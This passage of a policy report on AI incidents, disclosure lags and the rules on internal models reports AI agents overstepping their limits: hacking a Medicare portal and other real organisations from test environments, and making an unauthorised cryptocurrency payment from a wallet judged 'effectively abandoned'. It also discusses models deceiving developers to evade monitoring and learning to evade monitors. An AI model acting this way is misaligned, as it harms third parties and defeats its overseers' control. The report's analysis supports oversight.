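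Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* reports that Albanese complained OpenAI had taken "way too long". But his government also wanted to control when the breach became public. On 18 September, ministerial staff worried that OpenAI might publish first, and the agency's head of cybersecurity said he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach until both sides had approved it. An incident that a developer reports to a government may therefore still stay hidden from the public for a while, especially if it also embarrasses the government.

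Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI discovered the break-in through a review it began after the Hugging Face attack. Without that attack, OpenAI might not have searched its old records, and the break-in could still be unknown. Services Australia hadn't detected it, and the agent had taken too little to cause visible damage.

### One fault, four disclosure dates

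The security company Irregular tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. Its tests were supposed to run on isolated machines, but some machines could reach the internet, and the models hacked real organisations while attempting their exercises. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) dates the breaches to May and reports that Irregular told the developers in late July. Anthropic dates its own earliest case to April.

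Four companies heard about the same fault at about the same time, which makes this close to a natural experiment. Anthropic disclosed its case on 30 July and Meta in the first week of August. Google confirmed its case on 18 September, after Bloomberg had reported it. Most of Anthropic's delay came before it heard from Irregular, while close to half of Google's came afterwards. Some investigations may have been harder than others, but the seven-week gap between Anthropic and Google suggests that developers have a lot of freedom over when to disclose.

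Irregular may have known before the developers did. In Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blames human error and time pressure and says that the problem "was solved during the same day where everything happened". If he meant the day of the breaches, Irregular waited about two months to tell its clients. He could also have meant the day Irregular found the fault, and the company has published too few technical details to show which he meant.

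### Are companies getting faster?

OpenAI set up a public page for such incidents after the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the page listed 19 by mid-October, the earliest from January and most from May or June. OpenAI had added four that week, all from June, and hadn't known about three of them until August or September. One was the unauthorised cryptocurrency payment, in which a model found a wallet's details in public and reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

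But OpenAI doesn't always publish as soon as it knows. In early September it confirmed that its agents had been active on a German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that the company's leaders had known for weeks and said nothing. On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and introduced a new disclosure process (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Press coverage quoted in the Australian emails gave the deadlines as six business days for an incident that is ready to disclose and twelve for one that needs a minor investigation. Deadlines like these would have shortened the 29 days in the Medicare case, but not the first 54 days, when nobody at OpenAI had found the incident.

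The two most recent incidents in the table came out quickly, one within ten days and the other within a few weeks, so OpenAI may well have improved. It says it now monitors all its evaluation runs and all its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. But recent incidents would seem to come out quickly even if nothing had changed. Suppose half of all incidents always come out after ten days and the other half after four months. Someone who checks in mid-October for incidents from early October will find only the ten-day ones, because the others won't appear until February. Nobody can fairly judge how quickly incidents from autumn 2026 came out until spring 2027.

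### The cases nobody has disclosed

The two tables include only cases that eventually came out, so they miss the longest lags, which are among the cases that are still secret. GCHQ's 24-year lag would not be in the first table if the agency had stayed silent in 1997.

The Irregular breaches show how this works over a few weeks. When The Record, a cybersecurity news site, asked Irregular whether other clients had the same problem, the company declined to answer (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). A table made that day, 7 August, would have listed three developers with lags of two to four months. It would have missed Google's case, which had already happened, and Irregular had already told the developers concerned. When Google's case became public, its lag was longer than that of any breach by the other three that had been dated to May.

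California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, gives a rough idea of how many incidents may be missing from the public record. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state claims the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that this is more than OpenAI has published or outside researchers have found. OpenAI's page listed 19 incidents a month earlier, so if the claim is right, the public knew about fewer than a quarter. The two counts may not be comparable, though, because one entry on the page could include several losses of control, and some of the 80 may have been trivial. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found.

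A median lag can mislead if it leaves out incidents that are still hidden. Manifold Security, which sells protection against rogue AI agents, has collected 59 public incidents involving them from July 2025 to September 2026. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* gives the median time from an agent's first harmful action to disclosure as 70 days. In a list of 59, the median is the 30th shortest lag. If another 20 incidents stay hidden for longer than any on the list, the true median is the 40th shortest. If 60 do, the true median is longer than any lag Manifold recorded, because more than half of all incidents are still secret.

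Medical researchers face a similar problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They can correct for it because they know how many patients there are. Nobody knows how many AI incidents there have been, but two separate searches could provide an estimate. In an invented example, a developer finds 40 incidents in its records, outside researchers find 10, and 5 appear on both lists. The developer found 5 of the outsiders' 10, which suggests that it found about half of all incidents. The total would then be about 80, with about 35 on neither list. This estimate would be too low if both groups tended to find the same conspicuous incidents, which seems likely.

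The table may also be biased in the other direction. Journalists are more interested in a breach that a company kept quiet for three months than in one it reported the next day, so prompt disclosures probably get less attention and are easier to leave out. That would make disclosure look slower than it typically is, but it can't offset the omission of incidents that stay hidden for years.

Hidden capabilities are even harder to count, because a second search would find no trace of a model that stays inside its developer's network. Only someone with access to the developer's records could tell outsiders when the model first had a given capability.

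## What developers must tell regulators about internal models

Suppose a large AI company in California tests an unreleased model on 1 March 2027, finds that it does AI research far faster than the previous one, and starts using it for that research the same day. If the law is still as it was in December 2026, the company doesn't have to tell any regulator that day. Its first report would probably be a confidential summary of risks, sent up to three months later, and the public would have no right to see it.

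Four sets of rules could apply, and some of their duties had not yet started in December 2026.

| Rules | Start | What the company owes on an internal model | When | Can the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | August 2025 | A detailed report, if the model counts as placed on the market | On reaching the market, then after material changes | Not in full |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | A summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | No |
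| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | The same kind of summary | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 1 January 2027 for most duties | The same kind of summary | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | No |
| Illinois's audits | 1 January 2028 | An independent audit of compliance | Yearly | A summary and a redacted report |

### California: a summary by the end of April

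The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Before such a developer deploys a new model, it must publish a report summarising the risks it has assessed. But the bill defines "deploy" as making a model "available to a third party", so the company can use the model internally without publishing this report.

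The company must also follow its own published safety framework, which has to explain how the company reviews risks before deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". The law doesn't define "extensively", so the review might come before the model's first experiment or several weeks later. The company doesn't have to send the review to anyone outside at the time.

Every three months, the company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal ...". If it last did so on 31 January, the next summary is due on 30 April, 60 days after the discovery. If the model made research five times as fast, the company could do about ten months' worth of its earlier research in those 60 days.

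Even then, the office might not learn about the speedup. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or evades control. Faster research isn't on the list. A careful company would mention it anyway, because faster research could soon produce a model that does pose these risks, but a less careful one could report only that its current model poses little danger.

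The deadline is shorter for a "critical safety incident", which the company must report within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. A gain in capability alone doesn't count as an incident. Deception by the model counts if it "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around the company's monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

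Under California's law, a model that escapes without deceiving its developer might not count as a critical safety incident, because loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. On a plain reading, the law may not have required OpenAI to report its agents' break-ins at Hugging Face or the Medicare portal, since neither is known to have hurt anyone or caused catastrophic damage. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, late amendments limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm.

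The same amendments made the internal-use assessments confidential, although an earlier version of the bill would have made them public. The legislature's stated reason was that such information "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". The summaries are now exempt from public-records requests, and the office must restrict them to staff who need to know. From 2027 the office publishes an annual report on incidents, with the companies' names removed, but the law doesn't require it to publish anything about the summaries.

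The company can't legally lie about catastrophic risk, though it may stay silent. If its tests had found that the model could run a major cyberattack alone, it couldn't tell reporters that its internal models posed no new dangers. A false denial that research had sped up might be legal, because it might not count as a statement about catastrophic risk. The late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every 16 minutes.

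A breakthrough could also take a new model outside the law, which covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If a company found a method that needed a tenth of the computing, it could train an equally capable model with, say, 3 × 10^25 operations instead of 3 × 10^26. An improved version of a covered model would still be covered, because the threshold counts all of a model's training. California's Department of Technology must review the definition of a covered model every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes.

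### Which employees can speak

A safety tester who thinks the March model is dangerous can tell California's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The company may not punish the tester for reporting, or enforce a contract that forbids it, if the tester has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or created "a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from a catastrophic risk. If the company fires the tester and the case goes to court, the tester only has to show that the report probably contributed to the firing. The company must then prove, to a much higher standard, that it would have fired the tester anyway.

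These protections cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An engineer who trained the model and watched research accelerate would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking, but a sudden gain isn't illegal. Late amendments removed contractors from the bill. Journalists and outside evaluators such as METR aren't on the list of people whom employees may tell, so the employees best able to describe a breakthrough have little protection under this act if they do so publicly.

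Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company, send them monthly updates, and share the reports with directors every quarter. Illinois has similar duties, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents as an advance on California, although California's law already contains them. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions.

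### What New York and Illinois add

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which replaced the original text of the RAISE Act, copies most of California's wording, including the definition of "deploy". The company would send its quarterly summary to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. It would need the office's agreement to use a different schedule, whereas in California it only has to choose a reasonable one and inform the state.

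New York sets a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents. The company must report within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has happened, so its report on the deception it caught on 10 March would be due on 13 March instead of 25 March. The New York office may also pass the internal-use summaries to other government bodies, and it can write new reporting requirements without waiting for another statute. Of the states' regulators, it may therefore find it easiest to ask about research speedups.

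New York's act requires large developers to file a statement naming their main owners and a contact person, but the statement doesn't have to list their internal models. The act covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, so it might not cover a company that kept its model, and everyone who used it, in California.

Illinois has the same 72-hour deadline. Incident reports go to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). The state's most important addition is the audit. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that auditors must have shown competence in the safety of these models and can't have a financial interest in the developer or be paid based on the result. The developer must then post a high-level summary and a redacted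 report, as Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets out.

An audit in January 2028 would come ten months late for the March model. It would also test whether the company had followed the rules rather than how capable its models are. Still, an auditor could hardly judge whether the company had assessed its internal models without learning which models it had.

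All three state laws could be short-lived. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) warned in April that the New York and California laws "could be prime targets" for a challenge. It also noted that President Trump's policy framework calls for federal law to override state rules on AI development.

### Europe: does an internal model count?

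The EU's AI Act might require much more, but nobody has tested whether it covers a model like this one. As Kwon and Casper explain, the Act covers an AI system once a company puts it into service, which includes supplying it for the company's "own use". The rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, refer only to placing a model on the market. But under an explanatory passage in the Act, if a company builds its model into a system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market".

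A company that gives its model tools, code and chips so that it can run experiments has arguably built such a system. The Act exempts systems made for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development", but Kwon and Casper think this exemption is for things like models built for safety experiments, and shouldn't cover a system that speeds up commercial AI development. Their reading concerns systems used in the EU, so a company that used the model only in California would have a stronger case that the Act didn't apply.

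If the model counts as placed on the market, a company that has signed the Code of Practice must give regulators a detailed report. The report must describe the model's use, "including its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models", as Charnock and colleagues point out. This is the most direct question about AI research in any of the four sets of rules. If the model doesn't count, regulators mainly receive the company's safety framework, a high-level description of its procedures that may not mention the model. The Code also requires signatories to report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity.

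### Why the gaps persist

Kwon and Casper trace these problems to product-safety law, which assumes that a company finishes a product before selling it. But a model that helps build its successor is in use and in development at the same time. If regulators draw the line between development and use too early, they burden ordinary experiments, and if they draw it too late, a company can call anything research.

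Fixed reporting dates can also miss gradual gains in capability. A company might assess a model in January, then spend February training it on the company's own code and connecting it to other systems. By March the model could be far more capable, although no single change was large enough to require a new assessment. The company decides what counts as a substantial change, both in the US states and, to a large extent, under the European Code. These rules handle a sudden jump better, because a company would struggle to call it immaterial.

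Regulators also can't easily check what companies tell them, since the states require summaries but not the underlying test results. A US Senate bill from 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and model weights. But officials would have to know whom to ask, and they would have no reason to ask about a purely internal model. New York's filing requirement shows officials which companies to question, but not which models to ask about. By contrast, the US nuclear regulator keeps inspectors at power plants, and drug companies submit their trial plans before they start testing.

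Kwon and Casper describe several remedies without choosing among them. Duties could begin when a model does work that the company relies on, or gains access to sensitive infrastructure. That rule would cover the March model on its first day, but officials would depend on the company to tell them. A threshold for the total computing used to run a model would be easier to check, but it could include harmless models and miss dangerous ones. Kwon and Casper also suggest logs that regulators can inspect, fines that rise with revenue, and personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent internal systems.

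### What a useful report would contain

Charnock and colleagues propose specific questions in four categories because the laws are vague about what developers must report. They weigh the value of each category against the harm it could do.

| Category | Example of a disclosure | Why outsiders would want it | What worries developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of AI research, and how internal models differ from public ones | It reveals jumps and the pace of progress | Rivals learn about strategy and new training runs |
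| Use | How long models work without human steering | It suggests how far an error could spread | It exposes working methods and invites scrutiny |
| Safety measures | How the company monitors its models and tests the monitoring | Experts can find weaknesses | Attackers, or the models, could learn to evade it |
| Governance | Who has access and which uses are banned | It shows how few people control a powerful system | It could reveal poor internal controls |

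One proposal would have companies report every 90 days or whenever their internal use changes significantly, whichever comes first. Companies would then have to report the March discovery at once instead of on 30 April. The public would get a summary, while regulators and trusted evaluators would get the details.

If a company won't answer everything, the paper prioritises four questions: which worrying behaviours the company watches for and how it would respond, how its internal models' capabilities differ from its public ones', what safety measures it uses, and how much of the work on its training systems a human expert reviews. The paper chose these because they provide a lot of information for little burden. For example, Anthropic's policy already commits it to risk reports on internal models that may be more dangerous than its public ones.

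A developer that answered honestly about capabilities would reveal the March gain. But the short list leaves out two items from the full list that would help outsiders measure it: scores on research tests and the share of computing that goes to internal models. Both are more sensitive or take more work to produce. A regulator with only the short list could therefore learn that a gap had opened but not how quickly it was growing.

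Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written report can later be used against them. This deterrent works best if someone eventually checks what is happening inside the company. They accept that reports are hard to verify and point to METR's review in early 2026, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. In a separate exercise, a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

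### Kokotajlo's case for telling everyone

Kokotajlo wants much more of this information to be public. Writing for the AI Futures Project, he asks chief executives to declare that training AGI in secret would be unsafe and unethical, and to promise not to do it. He would back the promise with company commitments and regulation. Besides the public leaderboard of internal results, companies would give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model still in internal use. They would also publish a "safety case", their argument that their systems don't endanger the public, and let employees criticise it online without vetting their posts.

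He used to think that openness would make things worse by causing an intense race, which would be won by whoever cut corners on safety or used AGI to seize power. He later decided that the race was happening anyway, and that he had thought about openness too simply, as a choice between publishing a model's weights and hiding everything. A company can tell people what its model can do, and let scientists study it, while keeping the weights away from terrorists.

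He also used to think the best protection against abuse of power was for good people to reach AGI first. He now expects the situation to be so chaotic that even good people would be tempted to abuse their power, and he thinks wider knowledge would make it harder for a small group to take control. He also expects openness to bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to checking safety cases and looking for misaligned behaviour. He isn't confident about any of this, and is less confident about his specific proposals than about the case against secrecy.

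Under Kokotajlo's proposals, the leaderboard would reveal the capability, giving researchers access would partly release the model, and the training method would stay secret. California's law might not treat that access as deployment, because its definition excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model. If so, a company could let thousands of people test the March model without having to publish a transparency report.

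### What openness would cost

Public results could help rivals even if they reveal nothing about the method. A score far above everyone else's shows that some approach works, which could persuade a rival to spend more looking for it. Even if Kokotajlo is right that rivals wouldn't race any harder, they could still use a result to decide where to look. Confidential reports avoid most of this problem, and companies can also delay public reports.

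Giving researchers access to the model is riskier, because a rival could use the model's answers to train a copy. Suppose 10,000 researchers are each allowed to generate a million words a day, and a rival secretly controls 1% of the accounts. The rival could collect 9 billion words in 90 days. Monitoring and lower limits would reduce the risk, but lower limits would also make the model harder to study. The company would also have to supply the computing power.

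Reports can create security risks too. A description of how a company monitors its models could help a thief, or a model trying to escape notice. Charnock and colleagues would send such details to regulators and auditors through secure channels and leave them out of public versions. That reduces the risk, but each agency that holds the details gives thieves another place to steal them. The states' summaries would be less useful to a thief, partly because they give regulators less detail to check.

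The paperwork looks manageable for companies of this size. Quarterly summaries for three states come to twelve a year, and much of the text could be the same. Charnock and colleagues didn't estimate the staff time needed, but they expect companies to spend most of it at the start, when they have to list their internal models. Running research tests every quarter would take more work. Frequent deadlines could also encourage rushed reports, and a company that must disclose its findings may search less thoroughly for problems. California's wording gives companies another reason to search less, because a company that makes fewer assessments has less to summarise.

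### The promises of September 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. He committed Anthropic to this, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Later that month, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that companies had agreed at the White House to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

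There is little public evidence that the companies have kept these promises. The two best-documented cases of outside access, METR's review of four companies' internal models and its six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, came before September. They show that such access is practical, but each was temporary. It isn't publicly known whether permanent evaluators have started work at Anthropic or OpenAI, or whether all the accord's signatories have appointed auditors.

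The companies could make their promises partly enforceable under existing laws. California can fine a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", and that framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. If Anthropic wrote permanent evaluators into its framework, it could face a fine for shutting them out. But it could drop the commitment later if it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

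## Which people and governments would help speed up a takeoff

The AI companies that promised in September 2026 to let outsiders check on them were also trying to automate their own research. Investors, academics, governments and millions of customers were helping them, and several start-ups were trying to automate AI research first. Few of these people say they want an intelligence explosion, and some are afraid of one.

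### Three aims that sound alike

Some people simply want better AI sooner. A company can make faster progress without any self-improvement, by hiring more researchers or buying more chips.

Other people want automated research, in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers. This would probably make progress much faster, but a company could prevent that, for example by waiting three months before letting each new model work on the next one.

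Someone might also want a takeoff so fast that rivals, governments and the public couldn't respond in time. How fast it would have to be depends on who has to respond. An eight-month takeoff would be too fast for a government that needs a year to pass and enforce a law, but it might not be too fast for a rival three weeks behind.

Automated research is the most likely route to such a takeoff, but most public statements suggest that not everyone who works on it wants to outrun everyone else. These statements are better evidence about some aims than others. Companies attract staff and money by promising faster progress and automated research, so they have little reason to hide those aims. But anyone who wanted to outrun the government would have a strong reason to hide it.

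### What the large laboratories say they want

Altman announced in October 2025 that OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* (Faridi, 2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu has credited recursive self-improvement for his laboratory's latest advances and faster releases. The article uses the term for any AI that helps to improve its successors, so people may still be doing most of the work. *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (ABC News, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

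The laboratories want automated research partly because good researchers are scarce. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of the nonprofit Forethought Research puts the number of people behind the biggest innovations in double digits. Meta reportedly offered signing bonuses of $100 million to hire such people away from rivals. If an AI system could match them, its owner could run thousands or millions of copies.

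No large laboratory says it wants to outrun everyone else. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), but they also propose limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. OpenAI would rather have several competitors than a race with one winner, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) denies that Anthropic is rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI.

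The companies' actions can be harder to interpret. Anthropic removed a lot of material from METR's report before publication. In a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". If he is right, the cuts slow the industry down but also protect Anthropic's lead, so they may not reveal whether the company was motivated by safety or competition.

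### Start-ups built to automate research

Hanson's imaginary UberTool had to persuade investors to pay for tools that improve themselves. In 2026 real founders found this fairly easy.

*Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?* (Schlak, 2026) reports that Recursive Superintelligence raised more than $650 million within a few months. Its founders include Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, and Richard Socher, who had already built several AI companies. They want to build an AI that poses its own research questions, solves them and learns from each round, but they say little about how they plan to do it.

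Mirendil has a more open business plan. Dina (2026) reports in *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI* that two researchers founded it after barely a year at Anthropic and want to sell self-improving AI research to everyone. If they succeed, many companies would speed up together, making it harder for any one to outrun the rest.

The best-funded of these start-ups is Discovery Loop, founded in August 2026 by Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, and three colleagues. Dean announced in *Our Seed Round* (2026) that it had raised $1.2 billion and employed 43 people. Its AI agents have completed more than 5,000 automated loops of work on the company's own models and infrastructure, according to CNA's *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean's AI startup Discovery Loop raises $1.2 billion*. Outsiders can't tell how much progress this represents without knowing how much each loop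 improved the models or infrastructure.

Investors also use "self-improving" for much more limited products. Inc. Russia reports that Noeri raised $110 million, partly from the chipmaker Nvidia, to build specialised systems that learn from their mistakes in a customer's business. The customer's specialists approve each change. Such a system could save a company money for years without helping anyone build a more capable general model.

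Together, these four start-ups raised about $2.2 billion. That would have paid for only about six weeks of Anthropic's computing in the first half of 2026, so a start-up probably can't get ahead of the large laboratories by spending more. It would need a much better method, which is what Recursive and Discovery Loop are looking for.

Discovery Loop's investors don't all want the same thing. Its more than 200 individual backers include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that self-improving AI could threaten humanity's existence, and Yann LeCun, who has long dismissed such warnings. Dean's announcement doesn't include their reasons for investing. Venture funds have a simpler motive, which is profit. Clune told Schlak that he sees about a 10% chance of self-improving AI within two years and a 50% chance within five, and a fund can profit from odds like those. The most a fund can lose is the money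 it invested, even if the company succeeds and the result harms millions of people.

### Clune's three reasons

Clune has thought about the dangers for over a decade and says he has lost sleep over them. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, he gives three reasons for carrying on.

He first argues that superintelligence could cure all diseases, create abundance and stop people from destroying the natural world, and he thinks these gains outweigh the risks. But this argument compares building the technology with never building it, and most people who want to slow down are asking for a delay. Suppose AI would bring equal benefits in each of the next 50 years unless a catastrophe prevented all of them. Waiting a year would lose a fiftieth of the benefits, so it would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of catastrophe by more than about 2 percentage points. Someone whose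 child has leukaemia could reasonably reject this calculation, because the child might not survive the year.

Clune also believes people will inevitably make self-improving AI, so he wants to help make it as safe as possible. Much of his case depends on this argument.

Finally, he thinks self-improvement can make AI safer. He and others at Recursive have worked on methods that automatically search models for surprising abilities and failures, which can help developers fix the weaknesses. Researchers can already use these methods on existing models, so they are a good argument for automating safety research but a weaker one for building more capable systems. He would presumably reply that future models will need better tools than today's.

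Other researchers worry less. The International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the main AI conferences, scheduled a workshop on recursive self-improvement for April 2026, and its organisers expected more than 500 people. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told the magazine Foom that this was "unconscionable" and that the field was treating the subject like an obscure mathematics problem. Mingchen Zhuge, the workshop's main contact, accepted that the organisers could have been clearer about safety. He said the research was at an early stage and the organisers wanted to encourage a broad range of methods.

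The workshop's aim was automated research, and Zhuge said nothing that implies a wish to outrun anyone. A public workshop makes it harder to get ahead of competitors, since they can all send someone.

### Would others do it anyway?

If self-improving AI is coming whatever one person does, anyone who refuses to work on it seems only to lose influence. This argument can persuade people who fear the result, because it makes their fear a reason to take part.

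Even if something is certain to happen, people can change when it happens and how carefully others do it. Suppose 100 researchers each bring self-improving AI forward by a week, and these effects add up. Each could truthfully say that quitting would delay it by only a week, but together they bring it forward by almost two years. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

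Most of them probably have less effect than that, because their employers would replace them with people who are almost as good. A founder is harder to replace and adds a competitor, even if part of the new company's money would otherwise have gone to other AI firms.

A new competitor may also make its rivals hurry. As a made-up example, suppose each month of lost preparation adds half a percentage point to the risk of catastrophe. If a new company brings self-improving AI forward by two months, and frightened rivals bring it forward by two more, the company has added 2 points of risk. Its safety work would have to reduce the risk across the whole industry by more than 2 points to leave the world better off. A safety researcher at an existing company brings the date forward by perhaps a day, so their work needs to reduce the risk by far less to make up for it.

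Amodei argues that an AI company can influence how its competitors behave. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this the "Race to the Top" and thinks it works best for the leading company. He concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field".

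Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, draws the opposite lesson from that concession. He says that Anthropic's race to superintelligence leads others to race too. He considers even Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate, so he doesn't think raising other companies' standards is worth the extra speed. He adds that a company can raise standards from second place, as Amodei admits. If so, Anthropic could give up some speed and keep much of its influence.

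Two events in 2026 suggest that the others won't always go ahead. Anthropic held its Mythos model back from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that it had probably lost a significant part of its several-month lead by doing so, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. In September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models without knowing what its rivals were doing. OpenAI also says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. If they mean this, self-improving AI is less inevitable than Clune thinks. But Mirendil and Discovery Loop raised their money in the same year, and they might use a long pause by the leaders to catch up.

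So the argument is fairly good for a safety researcher whose employer will exist whether or not they work there. It is much weaker for a founder, who speeds up development and may have little influence over other companies. It can't justify the work of the whole industry, because if everyone in it stopped, no other developers would be left.

### People who welcome machines as successors

A few writers want much more from AI than better tools. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, predicted in *Mind Children* (1988) that intelligent machines would displace humanity, and he regarded them as its offspring. Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, argued in a 2023 talk, *AI Succession*, that people should prepare for AI to succeed humanity and shouldn't fear it. Like Clune, he considers this outcome inevitable, but he regrets it far less.

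Others value acceleration itself. The investor Marc Andreessen argued in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI causes deaths that AI could have prevented, and he compared this to murder. He expects people to stay in charge and use the machines. The founders of the "effective accelerationism" movement went further in 2022, writing that they had no particular loyalty to biological forms of intelligence.

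These beliefs don't require a fast takeoff. Someone could welcome machine successors in 300 years and still want every step to be slow and public. But a believer who expected most people to resist would have a reason to want the transition finished before they could. This group's beliefs therefore lead more directly than any other group's to acting before everyone else can respond, although in these texts its members mostly argue openly and try to persuade people.

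Jürgen Schmidhuber, who has studied self-improving AI for more than three decades, is harder to classify. He told Schlak that robots able to use human tools could build more robots and form a "civilization of machines". He called this the ultimate way to scale up towards superintelligence. He didn't say in the interview whether the machines should replace people.

The leaders of the large companies reject handing over control. EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman agree it would be a "terrible idea", though they differ on the risks and safeguards. Critics reply that a company can hand over control without wanting to. In November 2026 they accused Anthropic of "Handoverism", meaning that its plans would end with AI in power, and Amodei answered at length. In *AI #196*, Mowshowitz says the critics give Anthropic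 too much credit, because he thinks it has no plan.

### Governments in a race

Governments mostly seek faster progress and a lead over other countries. In 2017 China's State Council set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 describes a race for global dominance.

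A government that wants a permanent lead over its rival may still hope that its own courts and voters can keep up with AI research. In a takeoff, though, research fast enough to put the United States permanently ahead of China may also be too fast for Congress to keep up with.

The companies encourage governments to think about AI this way. OpenAI's November statement says that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. Amodei opposes stopping AI development partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Both arguments may be right, but they also help the companies get permits, contracts and protection from rules.

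The claim that China will go ahead anyway has the same weakness as Clune's claim about inevitability, because both depend on the other side's speed being fixed. Amodei wants the United States to keep restricting exports of advanced chips to China, and Mowshowitz agrees that there are ways to hold China back besides racing it. He also thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. If China needs a year to catch up, American companies can spend six months on safety and still be first, provided nobody steals their models in the meantime.

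Governments can also help by leaving companies alone. President Trump's administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety, according to ETV Bharat. A state can also pay for research on recursive self-improvement through its universities, even if it has no policy on takeoff. Schmidhuber and Zhuge, for example, both work at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology, which Saudi Arabia's king founded in 2009.

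### People who help without meaning to

A law firm that buys an Anthropic subscription to summarise contracts also helps pay for the company's next model. Gan's estimate of how Anthropic divides its computing implies that, for every $100 the company took in during the first half of 2026, it spent at most about $15 on computing for paying customers and at least $40 on computing for everything else, including research and free users.

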